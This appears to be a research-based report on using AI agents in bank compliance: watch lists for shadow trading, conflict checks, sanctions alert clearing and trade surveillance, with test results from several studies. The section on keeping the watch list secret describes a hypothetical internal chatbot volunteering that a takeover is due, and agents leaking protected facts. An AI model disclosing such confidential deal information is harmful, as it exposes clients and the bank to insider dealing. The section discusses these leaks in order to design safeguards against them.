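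The main case is *SEC v. Panuwat*. Matthew Panuwat was an executive at Medivation, a cancer drug developer. In August 2016, Medivation's chief executive indicated in an email that Pfizer would probably buy the company soon. Seven minutes later, Panuwat bought call options on another drug company, Incyte, according to *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* (Wilson, MacKay and colleagues, 2026). Call options gain value when the share price rises. Incyte's shares rose 7.7% when the acquisition was announced, and Panuwat made about $107,000. A jury found him liable in April 2024. The court then fined him three times his profit, the maximum the SEC had sought, according to *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty* (Baker and Erroll, 2024).

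Medivation and Incyte had no direct business relationship. The SEC relied mainly on Medivation's own policy, which barred employees with inside information from trading in the securities of "another publicly traded company". The policy then listed significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat argued that this list was complete and did not cover Incyte, which made different drugs for different cancers. The trial court treated the list as a set of examples.

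At the appeal hearing in June 2026, one judge called the SEC's reading a "stretch", while another suggested that any evidence of competition between the companies might be enough to uphold the verdict. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) concludes that Panuwat might at most win a new trial. The court had not ruled by early December. If it upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to recognise the theory, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*.

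Banks therefore have little guidance on which related companies to cover. The SEC called Medivation and Incyte "mid-cap" oncology companies, but Wilson and colleagues calculate that Incyte was worth $14.3 billion the day before the announcement. The usual mid-cap range is $2 billion to $10 billion, so a filter for mid-cap oncology companies, based on the SEC's description, would have missed Panuwat's trade.

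Wilson and colleagues tested whether a language model could identify the related companies instead. They chose 30 takeovers between 2013 and 2023, in five industries. For each one, Gemini 3.1 Pro read the target's annual discussion of its results and prospects, then named ten comparable companies. It then read the same section of those companies' reports and scored how similar each company was to the target. The researchers compared the scores with each company's share price movement on the day the takeover was announced, minus its sector's movement.

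The ranking was no better than chance. Across 217 observations, the rank correlation between similarity and price movement was +0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Randomly shuffling the price movements gave a correlation at least that far from zero 37% of the time. The average correlation per takeover was +0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to +0.18, so a strong average relationship is unlikely. Gemini did rank Incyte third for Medivation, but the case may have been in its training data.

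This is weaker evidence against using agents than it appears, because Gemini had selected all the companies in the comparison and the study had no control group of unrelated ones. The study shows that the model couldn't rank companies within its selection, but not whether the selection as a whole was worth monitoring. For example, when the banks BB&T and SunTrust merged, all the comparable banks rose regardless of their rank. The study counts this case against the theory, but a compliance officer might have wanted all those banks on the watch list.

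A one-day price movement is also a rough substitute for the legal test, which asks whether a reasonable investor would have considered the information important. And the sample may be unrepresentative, because the researchers picked the takeovers from candidates that Gemini suggested.

An agent could still suggest related companies for a compliance officer to consider adding to the watch list. Barring trades in all of them would be much more costly. If each deal had ten related companies, a bank with 60 live deals might have to restrict 600 companies that it has no confidential information about.

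### Conflict checks on new mandates

A conflict check also depends on knowing who owns whom. Before the bank agrees to advise Alder, it has to identify Alder, Birch, their parents and subsidiaries, and any other known bidder. Software can then search the bank's records of mandates, loans and shareholdings for all of them. If the bank is already advising Kestrel on a financing and nobody notices Kestrel's link to Birch, the bank could work for both sides of the takeover.

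Deciding whether a match is a real conflict usually takes judgement. The bank may have finished advising Birch three years ago but still hold its confidential forecasts. It may own Birch shares itself, or hold them for clients. An agent can find the engagement letters and summarise what the bank promised. Senior staff then have to decide whether to decline the mandate, ask the clients for consent or separate the teams, and their decision may depend on conversations that nobody recorded.

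An agent shouldn't clear a conflict just because an information barrier exists. Lipton and Mazur, in *The Chinese Wall*, argued that a barrier alone falls short of what the average public investor expects, and doubted that courts would accept it as a defence. They wanted restricted lists and limits on recommendations to reinforce it. No published test appears to measure how well agents check new mandates for conflicts.

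The answer to a conflict check can reveal a deal. If a banker asks whether the bank could help Cedar bid for Birch, and the agent replies that the bank already acts for another bidder, the banker has learned about Alder's plan. The agent should send the detailed result only to the control room, the compliance team that handles inside information. That team can decide what to tell the banker.

### Keeping the watch list secret

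An agent that can search every department's files has more access than almost any employee. According to Proskauer's summary, the SEC staff report raised a similar concern about senior managers and others "above the wall", who may receive inside information with few controls. Unlike those managers, the agent may also answer questions from thousands of people.

Shen imagines a trader asking an internal chatbot to summarise the bank's activity in a particular share over the past 30 days. The chatbot gives the trading volume, then adds that the company's takeover is due to be signed the following Wednesday. *Loyal Agents* (2026), a study of agents that act for someone with secrets to protect, describes similar leaks, in which an agent making a legitimate request to another party volunteered a fact to support it.

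Shen mainly recommends limiting the agent to files the person asking is allowed to see. Where a barrier already separates two divisions, Shen recommends giving each its own version of the tool. Telling the agent to keep Birch secret is weaker protection, because the agent still has the information and may reveal it by mistake.

The agent that checks orders doesn't need the watch list, because that list doesn't bar trades. A separate surveillance system can compare completed trades with the watch list and report only to compliance. The trader then gets the same answer for Birch as for any other unrestricted share.

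Some agents need access to the list, such as one that helps the control room investigate alerts. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a further safeguard for agents that handle private records. A second model call receives only the protected records and the proposed answer, and blocks the answer unless it judges the two unrelated. This can catch a protected fact that the first model included without being asked. But if the checker blocks answers about Birch and allows similar answers about Cedar, an employee who asks about both can guess that Birch is on the list.

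Refusals therefore need to be the same whether or not there is a secret. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a method for testing whether models keep to an assigned role, includes a specification for handling financial clients' information that treats confirming or denying that someone is a client as a clear breach. The same rule makes sense for the watch list. If the agent says "no" when asked about Cedar and "I can't discuss that" when asked about Birch, the second answer reveals the secret. A safer reply, whichever company the user asks about, would be "This assistant does not provide information about mandates or compliance lists."

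Requests to trade are harder to answer neutrally. Compliance may have to refuse a purchase of watch-list shares if, for example, the employee works close to the deal team. Suppose a bank refuses 40 staff requests each month, 38 for ordinary reasons such as a minimum holding period and 2 because of secret deals. If it explains only the 38, employees can infer a deal from any unexplained refusal. If it answers all 40 with "This request is not approved, and compliance does not give reasons", the chance that a given refusal is because of a deal is only 5%, based on the message alone. An employee who knows that no ordinary reason applies still has reason to suspect a deal.

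The agent can explain a refusal based on the restricted list, because staff can already see that list. But this also means staff can tell when a refusal wasn't based on it, so these refusals can't disguise those based on the secret watch list. If only requests involving the watch list wait for a person to review them, the delay can also reveal that a company is on it, so the bank may need to release all its answers at fixed times.

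Logs need the same protection as the list. An agent's log may contain the question, every database search and the results, so engineers who fix faults could read about Birch without opening the watch list. The SEC found in its examinations that brokers often monitored which employees accessed electronic sources of confidential information. If an agent makes every search through one shared account, the bank can't tell which employee got the information unless the log identifies the person who asked.

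Searches outside the bank can also leak information about a deal. If an agent looks up Birch's subsidiaries on the day the bank takes the mandate, the search provider has a record of the bank's sudden interest. The bank can avoid this by updating the ownership table for all listed companies on a fixed schedule, so that Birch is looked up whether or not there is a deal.

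## How accurately do language models clear sanctions alerts?

In the most direct public test so far, three language models wrongly cleared between 1.5% and 2.2% of the sanctioned people whose alerts they reviewed. A simple rule that compares birth dates would have cleared none of them, but would have sent more innocent customers to investigators. Most misses happened earlier, in the name search that raises the alerts, which overlooked more than three times as many sanctioned people as any model did.

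### Why name searches flag the wrong people

Sanctions screening begins with fuzzy matching, a search for near matches. One common similarity score, Levenshtein distance, counts the single-character edits (insertions, deletions or replacements) needed to turn one name into another. "Jon" and "John" are one edit apart.

Matching names by edit distance works badly for transliterated names, because Arabic and Russian names have no single correct spelling in Latin letters. Abd al-Rahman can become Abdurrahman in Turkish, which is four edits away, ignoring capitals. Abd al-Rahim, a different name, is three edits away. A threshold loose enough to catch the Turkish spelling will also flag people called Abd al-Rahim.

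A plain edit count also fails when the same words appear in a different order, as in "Aishah Hamid" and "Hamid Aishah". This is easier to fix. Token sort puts the words of both names in alphabetical order before comparing them. Another method, token set, gives a perfect score when one name contains every word of the other. But then a customer called Siti Aishah binti Hamid matches a listed Aishah Hamid perfectly, as does anyone else whose longer name includes those two words.

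Many tools combine several methods. OFAC's search tool added a third algorithm in January 2021, according to OFAC's *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021). One of the original two, Jaro-Winkler, gives extra weight to the first letters of a name. OFAC advised anyone who had tested the older version to test again, because the same search could now return different names.

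Comparing names cannot distinguish two people who have the same name. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, who have different national identity numbers and whose fathers have different names. A rule-based matcher from OpenSanctions, which combines sanctions lists from around the world, also compared dates and identifiers but still gave the pair a score of 0.98 out of 1.

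Researchers have tested language models on two tasks that are easy to confuse. In record matching, a model decides whether two records describe the same person or company. In clearing an alert, it decides whether there is enough evidence to rule out a match, ideally under a bank's written policy. Suppose a customer called Khalid Mehmood triggers an alert, and the bank has no birth date or identity number on file. A model could reasonably judge that the records probably describe different people, but a cautious policy would still send the alert to an investigator.

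### Do two records match?

In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Federal Reserve Board researchers Allen and Hatfield (2025) compared language models with fuzzy matching on 2,756 pairs of names or addresses. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and paired each with an identical copy, an unrelated entry, a variant that should match, and a similar entry that should not. They used GPT-4o to help write the last two kinds. For "Havin Bank Limited", the variant was "Havin Bank Ltd" and the similar entry was "Haven Banking Co."

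They tested a larger and a smaller model from each of four families (Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova). Each model scored every pair from 0 to 100, as did Levenshtein, Jaro-Winkler, token sort and token set. For a stronger baseline, the researchers first expanded abbreviations such as "ltd" and "rd", then used a weighted method that picks among several fuzzy scores. Averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models raised 92% fewer false positives than this baseline and found 11% more of the true matches. The smaller models raised 80% fewer and found about as many matches as the larger ones. (The 11% is relative, so a baseline that found 80 of 100 matches would rise to about 89.)

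The 92% depends on what counts as a false positive. In this test, "Mellot Insurance Corp." counted as a different company from Mellat Insurance Company, so flagging it was an error. A compliance officer might well want that alert, because the sender of a payment could have mistyped the name or altered it on purpose. Some of the models' advantage may come from agreeing with GPT-4o about which differences are trivial. The study also left out personal names, and the main languages of its ten countries all use the Latin alphabet.

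The models were slow. A larger one took 0.45 seconds per pair on average, roughly 25,000 times as long as the fuzzy methods. At that speed, comparing one customer with 7,000 listed names, one after another, would take almost an hour. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a tiered design:

1. If the two names are identical, software reports a match.
2. Otherwise, software calculates the weighted fuzzy score. It treats anything below 45 as a non-match and anything above 98 as a match.
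3. The language model judges only the pairs in between.

This cut the larger models' average time by 45% with practically the same accuracy, and using only the fastest of them halved it again. Half the test pairs were close cases by design, whereas most comparisons with a real list involve obviously different names, so the time saved could be much greater in practice. The researchers chose the limits of 45 and 98 from results on their own test data, and a bank would need to find its own limits. The researchers expect payment screening to need such a design because it must be almost instant. Account opening is slower and could use language models more freely.

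Smith and colleagues used real records and a much larger dataset, with 755,540 pairs from 293 sources. Analysts at OpenSanctions had judged two-thirds of the pairs. The rest were inferred automatically from those judgements and are all matches. For example, once an analyst merges two records of a politician, the records of that politician's office merge too. The researchers ran each method on a sample of the pairs. The table shows both kinds of error, calculated from their results with the standard prompt.

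| Method | True matches missed | Non-matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | 0.6% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.6% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.3% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 3% |

Smith and colleagues rank the methods by F1, which combines the share of true matches found with the share of reported matches that are correct. GPT-4o came first with 99.0%, against 91.3% for the rule-based matcher, and they conclude that record matching is approaching a practical ceiling. For sanctions, however, the share of true matches found (the first column) matters more, and on that measure the rule-based matcher did at least as well as any language model. It did so by also accepting most of the non-matches, because OpenSanctions prefers to catch every possible match and have its analysts reject the false ones.

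Claude Opus 4.5 missed about 14 times as many matches as Claude 3 Haiku, although it is much newer and more capable. The two seem to differ mainly in how readily they reject a possible match. The prompt told every model to look for conflicts between the records, and Smith and colleagues found that models often gave too much weight to small errors, such as a date one day off.

The miss rates may also be too low. About 44% of the true matches are the automatic ones. If a method got all of those right, its miss rate on the matches analysts judged would be nearly twice the figure in the table.

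The models' other common error was to reject genuine matches written in different scripts. Such pairs make up only about 4% of the benchmark, so they barely affect the totals. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested the effect of script on pairs of names, such as aliases and birth names. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, recognised 35.1% of the Marathi pairs that belonged to the same person when both names were in Latin letters, but only 8.5% when both were in Devanagari, Marathi's usual script.

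### Clearing alerts with an expert on call

*Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 11,846 real alerts from TikTok Pay, a payment service owned by ByteDance, which employs several of the researchers. Each alert paired an applicant with a possible match on a risk list. The lists covered sanctions, politically exposed persons and suspected fraudsters. Only 156 alerts were true matches.

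Their agent, ARIA, makes an initial decision and then answers set questions about its reasoning, such as what it assumed and whether it has the relevant rule. If its confidence is moderate or low, it sends a question to a member of the compliance team. It stores the answer with a date so that newer rules can replace older ones. The researchers limited how many questions it could send. The table converts their percentages for GPT-4o into numbers of cases.

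| Version | True matches missed (of 156) | Innocent applicants wrongly matched (of 11,690) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without help | 46 | about 4,050 |
| ARIA, up to 1,000 questions | 17 | about 2,310 |
| ARIA, 3,121 questions | 9 | about 1,390 |

The experts' answers helped a lot, but even the best version did poorly on both measures. A match usually stops the applicant from opening an account, so about 1,390 innocent people would have been turned away unless someone checked the agent's decisions.

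The best version also asked an expert about roughly a quarter of all cases. In a worked example, the expert's answer becomes the agent's final decision. If He and colleagues scored the whole experiment that way, part of ARIA's accuracy comes from the experts. It would also mean that the agent was confident enough not to ask about the 9 remaining misses, so a rule of "escalate when unsure" would not have caught them.

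### Clearing alerts under a written policy

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) reports a test that is closer to level-1 review at a bank. Huyut works for Kuveyt Türk, a Turkish bank, but used no bank data. Huyut pre-registered the test, fixing the hypotheses and statistical tests before giving any model the study data.

The watch list in this test had 7,103 entries from the UK and EU sanctions lists, all for people with a recorded birth date. Huyut generated 12,200 synthetic customers, of whom 1,200 were listed people. The listed people's names took six forms: the exact name, an alias, a Turkish spelling of an Arabic name, a Turkish version of a Cyrillic name, a reordered or shortened name, and a name with typing errors. Half had a birth date that matched the list, and the rest had a small discrepancy, such as a swapped day and month or a year off by one.

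The 11,000 innocent customers included two difficult groups. Namesakes had a listed person's name but a birth date at least five years away from any listed date. Near-name customers had a listed person's exact birth date and a different but similar-looking family name. The rest were a general population with random birth dates.

A fuzzy search with a threshold of 85 raised 5,823 alerts. The policy for clearing them ran to 291 words and required clear evidence that the customer was not the listed person. Two things counted as clear evidence:

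- The birth date conflicts with every date on the list entry. Small discrepancies do not count as conflicts.
- The name differs from every name and alias on the entry. Differences in spelling, transliteration or word order, or a missing part, do not make it a different name.

A different nationality was not enough by itself. Every other alert had to go to level 2.

Huyut tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash Next and Gemma 4 31B. A bank can run open-weight models on its own computers, which matters in Turkey, where banks must keep their main systems in the country. Each model received one alert at a time, with the policy, the customer's record and the full list entry. It returned assessments of the name and the date, a decision and a reason. If software could not read the reply, the alert went to level 2.

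For comparison, a deterministic date rule cleared every alert with a conflicting birth date and sent the rest to level 2. The table gives the results as registered. The miss rates cover only the 1,117 listed people for whom the search raised an alert.

| Method | Listed people wrongly cleared | Innocent customers sent to level 2, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| No level-1 review | 0% | 135.5 |
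| Date rule | 1.8% | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5% | 0.6 |

Gemma sent 7 innocent customers to investigators, while the date rule sent 298. The difference comes from the near-name customers, who have the same birth date as a listed person. The date rule sends them all on, but a model can recognise that their family name is different.

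Huyut also tried a stricter rule that cleared every customer whose birth date was not an exact match. It missed 49.1% of the listed people, because half of them had a small discrepancy.

### How 21 birth dates reversed the result

Huyut had decided in advance that a model would pass the safety test if its miss rate was no more than 2 percentage points above the date rule's, after allowing for chance. All three models passed, and Gemma seemed to miss slightly fewer people than the rule did.

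Huyut traced all of the date rule's misses to one bug in the program that generated the customers. The rule should not have missed anyone, because Huyut had not meant to give any listed customer a conflicting date of birth. To create a small discrepancy, the program sometimes changed one digit of the day. If that produced day 0 or a day above 28, the program used the 18th instead. A listed person born on the 30th could therefore become a customer born on the 18th, which the policy treats as a conflict because both digits changed.

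The bug affected 21 customers, 20 of whom had alerts. The date rule cleared all 20, as the policy required, but each clearance counted as a miss. DeepSeek and Gemma sent all 20 to level 2, and Qwen sent 19. Those decisions counted as successes even though they contradicted the policy.

Without these customers, the date rule misses none of the remaining 1,097 listed people with alerts, while the models miss 17 to 24. The models' miss rates are 1.6 to 2.2 percentage points higher than the rule's. The upper ends of the confidence intervals are 2.5 to 3.2 points, above the limit of 2, so no model passes.

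Huyut made this correction after seeing the results. Rerunning the test with repaired data would have given better evidence, but Huyut did not do this. Still, the lower ends of the intervals are above zero, so the models very probably missed more people than the rule.

The rule's perfect score also calls for some caution because it results from how Huyut built the data. A real listed person may carry forged papers with a different birth year, or the list may have the wrong date. The date rule would clear that person every time, and a model following the same policy should too, but this test cannot show how often such cases would occur.

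Compared with the date rule, Gemma avoided 291 investigations but added 17 misses, or about 17 investigations avoided per extra miss. DeepSeek avoided only about 4 per extra miss. These ratios would be much higher at a real bank, where listed people are far rarer than one customer in ten. If they were 100 times rarer, Gemma would avoid about 1,700 investigations per extra miss. But dealing with a sanctioned person is illegal however much time the bank saves.

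### How each model went wrong

The three models made different mistakes. In 18 of its 21 misses, DeepSeek wrongly called the customer's birth date a conflict, and nearly all its misses involved small discrepancies that it should have tolerated under the policy. Smith and colleagues saw the same error in record matching.

Gemma made more errors with names. In 11 of its 17 misses, it treated the customer's name as a different name, typically because the words were in another order or contained a typo.

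In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen judged both the name and the date compatible with the list entry but still cleared the alert. Its analysis was correct in these cases, so a reviewer who read only the reason could miss the wrong decision. Ordinary software can catch these errors by checking whether the decision follows from the two assessments.

All three models stated the date status correctly in 98.3% to 98.5% of alerts. That is good for a language model, but a few lines of ordinary code can compare the dates without error.

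### Most misses happen before the model

A model can clear or escalate only the alerts it receives. Huyut's fuzzy search raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed people, and how often it missed someone depended heavily on the form of the name. The second column of figures shows the results with an added embedding-model search, which can also compare the customer's name with names in their original script.

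| Form of the name | Found by fuzzy search | Found with embeddings added |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Alias | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Reordered or shortened | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Typing errors | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Turkish version of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic name | 69.0% | 74.0% |
| All | 93.1% | 94.9% |

The accuracy of the whole process is the product of the accuracies of its two stages. The fuzzy search found 1,117 of the 1,200 listed people, or 93.1%. Gemma, the model that missed the fewest, passed on 98.5% of those, or 1,100 people. Together, the two stages caught 91.7% of the listed people and missed 100. The search accounted for 83 of those misses, so a perfect model would have raised the total only to 93.1%.

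With the embedding search added, Gemma sent 1,120 listed people (93.3%) to level 2, slightly more than a perfect model could have sent without it. The wider search raised 1,560 more alerts, but Gemma still sent only 0.6 innocent customers per 1,000 to investigators. The best argument for using a model here may be that it clears false positives with little effort, so a bank can search more widely. The extra listed people found may outnumber those the model wrongly clears.

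Searches at real firms may miss more listed people than Huyut's did. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published findings from recent casework and data in *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms*. In its screening tests, systems identified the right sanctioned party in 90% of exact-match alerts and in 75% when the name appeared in a variant form, according to A-Team Insight. Some of the misses happened because systems excluded names that had only one word or contained a digit, cut off long names at a character limit, or gave a lower score because of a title. If a search finds only 75% of listed people, then even with a model as accurate as Gemma reviewing the alerts, the whole process catches only about 74%.

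Sweden's financial regulator, FI, found a similar weakness when it tested the automated screening systems of 19 banks. None of the systems identified every name on the sanctions lists.

### A date check before the model

Huyut proposes dividing the work differently, so that ordinary software handles the dates and the model handles only the names:

1. Software compares the customer's birth date with every date on the list entry. If they clearly conflict, it clears the alert.
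2. For the remaining alerts, the model judges whether the customer's name is a different name from those on the entry.
3. The process clears an alert on the name alone only if the model is confident and the name is not close to a transliteration of a listed one. Everything else goes to level 2.

Huyut did not test this design, but the causes of the misses suggest roughly what it could achieve. Removing the date errors would leave 3 of DeepSeek's 21 misses, 11 of Gemma's 17 and 18 of Qwen's 24. Checking that each decision follows from the model's own assessments would catch another 17 of Qwen's, leaving 1. The real numbers could differ, because the models would be answering a different question. The stricter treatment of names would also send more innocent customers to investigators, and someone would have to define how close to a transliteration a name can be before the alert goes to an investigator.

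The design needs a birth date for both the list entry and the party being screened. Huyut used only list entries that had one, but older US entries sometimes lack identifying information that is now routine, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*. In that 2026 round, the Treasury improved the identifying information on 22 entries. Payment messages often give a name and account number but no birth date, and companies don't have birth dates. The date check is therefore more useful for screening individual customers than payments.

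Huyut also recommends that people re-read a sample of the cleared alerts, since these include the misses. A random sample would contain very few misses, so a bank using Gemma could concentrate on alerts that the model cleared because of the name, a smaller group that would include most of its errors. From July 2027, an EU rule will require meaningful human intervention in some automated decisions about customers.

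### Human reviewers, real customers and stronger models

None of the four studies measured how often human reviewers make the same mistakes. He and colleagues list human experts at 100% for both true matches and innocent applicants, with an average of 12 minutes per case. But the study probably used the experts' own decisions as the correct answers, which would guarantee a perfect score.

According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings from a review of sanctions systems and controls* (2026), poor handling of alerts was a common cause of the suspected breaches that firms reported, and some staff had resolved alerts incorrectly. These findings don't include an error rate. A model that wrongly clears 2% of real matches would be an improvement if a bank's level-1 reviewers wrongly clear 5%, but a serious step backwards if they wrongly clear 0.1%. A bank could measure both error rates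 by adding invented alerts with known answers to its reviewers' normal queue, then giving the same alerts to the model.

Only He and colleagues used real alerts, which came from a payment app and covered other lists as well as sanctions. Huyut's customer records contained typing errors and spelling variants that a program generated from rules. Real customers may also have incomplete records or may be trying to hide who they are.

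Stronger models might do better than the ones Huyut tested, which were mid-sized and ran with reasoning mode off. More capable models seem less likely to contradict their own analysis, as Qwen did. But Claude Opus 4.5's results in record matching suggest that capability alone doesn't make a model cautious about ruling out a match. No study covered here has tested a leading proprietary model on clearing sanctions alerts under a fixed written policy.

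Huyut's models also had only the record they received to decide from. A human reviewer following OFAC's recommended steps can ask the customer for a birth certificate, or compare a passport with published photographs of a well-known sanctioned official. An agent with the right tools could do some of this, and might settle alerts that a model without them can only guess at or pass on.

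## How well do agents investigate trades, customers and payments?

Published tests cover only parts of this work, and none appears to give a miss rate for an agent on a bank's real trading alerts. On synthetic trades, four language models did about as well as simple fixed rules, or worse. An agent that read the news about customers gave sanctioned people much higher risk scores than it gave computer scientists. Most of the transfers that another agent reported when tracing stolen cryptocurrency were correct, but in the three largest cases it found less than 2% of the transfers it was looking for.

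### How a surveillance alert works

A spoofing rule searches order records for a pattern. Suppose a trader who wants to sell 500 Birch shares first places an order to buy 20,000. Other traders see the demand and raise their bids. The trader sells the 500 shares at the better price and cancels the large order. A simple rule might flag any cancelled order at least ten times the account's usual size if the same account traded in the opposite direction within a minute. The rule needs data on cancelled orders, which some firms left out of their monitoring, according to the FCA's *Market Watch 69* (2022), a newsletter on market conduct.

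Rules for detecting insider dealing usually start from an event and look back at earlier trades. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024) lists the common triggers as price-sensitive news, a large price move, or both. When Alder's bid becomes public and Birch's shares jump, the system lists the accounts that bought Birch in a set period beforehand. A few firms set that period at 24 hours, although inside information can exist for weeks. A 24-hour rule would miss the settlements employee who bought nine days before the announcement, and only the watch list would catch him.

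The firm also has to decide how large a price move must be to count as significant. A move that is unusual for a government bond may be routine for a small company's shares. A single threshold for both will either miss suspicious bond trades or produce too many alerts about the shares.

### What an agent could add

Suspected insider dealing accounted for over 87% of the suspicious transaction and order reports that UK firms filed in 2024, according to A-Team Insight. Order records often show manipulation directly, but they rarely show what a buyer knew. A reviewer has to judge that by combining the trades with staff dealing records, news and messages.

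An agent could do much of this. For the settlements employee, it could build a single timeline of the start of the deal, his messages with the deal team, his purchase and the announcement. It might also find an innocent explanation, such as a newspaper rumour about Birch on the morning he bought.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The FCA criticised firms that escalated an alert only if they saw an obvious link between the client and the issuer or the source of the information. The absence of a link is not necessarily enough to close an alert. An agent that has searched 10,000 messages can make the absence of a link sound more convincing, but it is still a weak reason to clear the trade.

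The FCA also found procedures that required analysts to look for signs of market abuse without explaining what the signs were. Some of those analysts closed alerts that they should have escalated. If a bank puts such a procedure in an agent's instructions, the agent is likely to wrongly close alerts too.

### Why misses are hard to count

Because there are so few confirmed cases in which to count misses, many researchers insert invented manipulation into market data, according to *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026). One earlier group used SEC lawsuits from 2003 to label hours of trading by hand. The 2026 paper uses dates from documented enforcement cases and treats all other days as unverified, since they may not have been free of manipulation. This method can measure the share of known cases that are caught,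 but it can't reliably count false positives or provide information about manipulation that was never discovered.

A steady supply of good alerts doesn't prove that a system works, either. The FCA describes a firm whose rule for corporate bonds should have flagged trades made shortly before a large price move. Because of a coding mistake, the rule worked only if the firm also traded the bond on the day the price moved. If a client bought a rarely traded bond on Monday and the price jumped on Wednesday, there was no alert unless the firm also traded the bond on Wednesday. The rule still produced many good alerts for frequently traded bonds, some of which led to reports to the FCA, so the firm believed for years that it was working. The firm discovered the fault only after front-office staff raised a suspicion and compliance staff found no matching alert.

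Outside researchers can do little to fill the gap. *An Explainable Market Integrity Monitoring System with Multi-Source Attention Signals* (2026) points out that exchanges hold the detailed order data and that researchers can't validate methods without access to them.

In the FCA's 2024 *Market Abuse Surveillance TechSprint*, nine teams spent three months applying AI to market abuse that is hard to detect, such as manipulation across several markets. The chairman of the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, has said the agency is building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that agencies are using AI to monitor exposures and communications. But no regulator or exchange appears to have published error rates for an AI agent in trade surveillance, and there are very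 few academic tests.

### Four models on synthetic trades

The most detailed public test comes from Luo and colleagues, who also tested the models on order rules. They generated 900 marked trades, half of them manipulative, covering five kinds of manipulation, including spoofing, wash trading (buying and selling to oneself) and "pump and dump" (driving a price up and then selling). A model saw each marked trade with up to four records on either side and decided whether it was part of a manipulation. It had no news, messages or tools for finding more records, so the test measured judgement more than investigation.

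The table shows each method's recall (the share of manipulative trades it flagged) and precision (the share of its flags that were correct). For comparison, the researchers ran a set of fixed rules and a logistic regression, a simple statistical model trained on 900 other labelled trades.

| Method | Manipulative trades flagged | Flags that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.9% | 62.6% | 60.6% |
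| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.7% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable | 75.3% | 75.1% | 70.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.7% | 59.5% | 70.9% |
| Fixed rules | 72.2% | 79.7% | 70.0% |
| Logistic regression | 90.4% | 90.4% | 89.2% |

The models did best on spoofing, where one record can contain most of the evidence. In one example, an account had cancelled seven large orders and completed two tiny ones, and all four models flagged the marked trade correctly. Three of the four had F1 scores below 46% on pump and dump. The models also sometimes flagged the wrong account. When one account made a 29-share purchase amid another's repeated 300-share trades, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek flagged the small purchase as wash trading.

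The logistic regression was trained on trades from the same generator as the test trades, which used a single mechanism for each kind of manipulation, whereas the language models had no examples. It scored 100% on spoofing, probably because it had learned how this generator produces spoofing. A bank might struggle to reproduce this advantage, since few banks have hundreds of confirmed manipulative trades to train on. However, the fixed rules needed no training and matched the best language models on F1.

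The results also depended on details that should not matter. In one version of the test, the account names hinted at the trader's role. Replacing them with neutral names lowered the models' F1 scores by 8 to 18 percentage points, although the trades were identical. The table shows the scores with neutral names. Rewording the prompt and reordering its parts lowered Claude Fable's score by a further 8 points in one variant and raised it by 2 in another.

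Precision would be far lower in real use, because half the test trades were manipulative and few real trades are. Claude Fable's figures imply that it flagged very roughly a quarter of the innocent trades. If 100 trades in 10,000 were manipulative, it would flag about 75 of them and about 2,500 innocent ones, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

### Reading the news about a customer

Banks also search for adverse media, meaning public reports that link a customer to crime or corruption. Keyword searches produce many false positives. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, built an agent that reads the articles instead:

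1. It searches the web for the person's name and takes the top ten results.
2. It extracts the text of each page and selects the most relevant passages.
3. For each page, a language model answers three questions on a scale from 0 to 1: how likely the page is to be about a person of that name, how negative it is, and how risky the reported activity is.
4. The model reads all the scores and reasons, then gives a final score for how risky it would be to do business with the person.

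The researchers tested three models on four groups of people: computer scientists who publish a lot (the "clean" names), politically exposed persons (people with prominent public roles), people on regulators' watchlists for things like fines or bans, and people under US sanctions. The table gives the average final scores.

| Group | GPT-4.1-Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
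| Clean names | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Politically exposed | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Regulatory watchlists | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Sanctioned | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

GPT-4.1-Mini's average scores for clean and sanctioned people are far apart, but it could still have missed some sanctioned people. If it gave 80% of them a score of 0.9 and the other 20% a score of 0.05, their average would still be 0.73. Chernakov and colleagues don't report the group sizes or how many people would fall below a given cut-off.

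The sanctioned people and the prominent computer scientists were also easy to tell apart. A web search for a sanctioned person often finds the sanctions notice, and banks already screen for those names. Prominent computer scientists have many pages about their work, whereas a search for an ordinary customer with a common name may return ten pages about other people.

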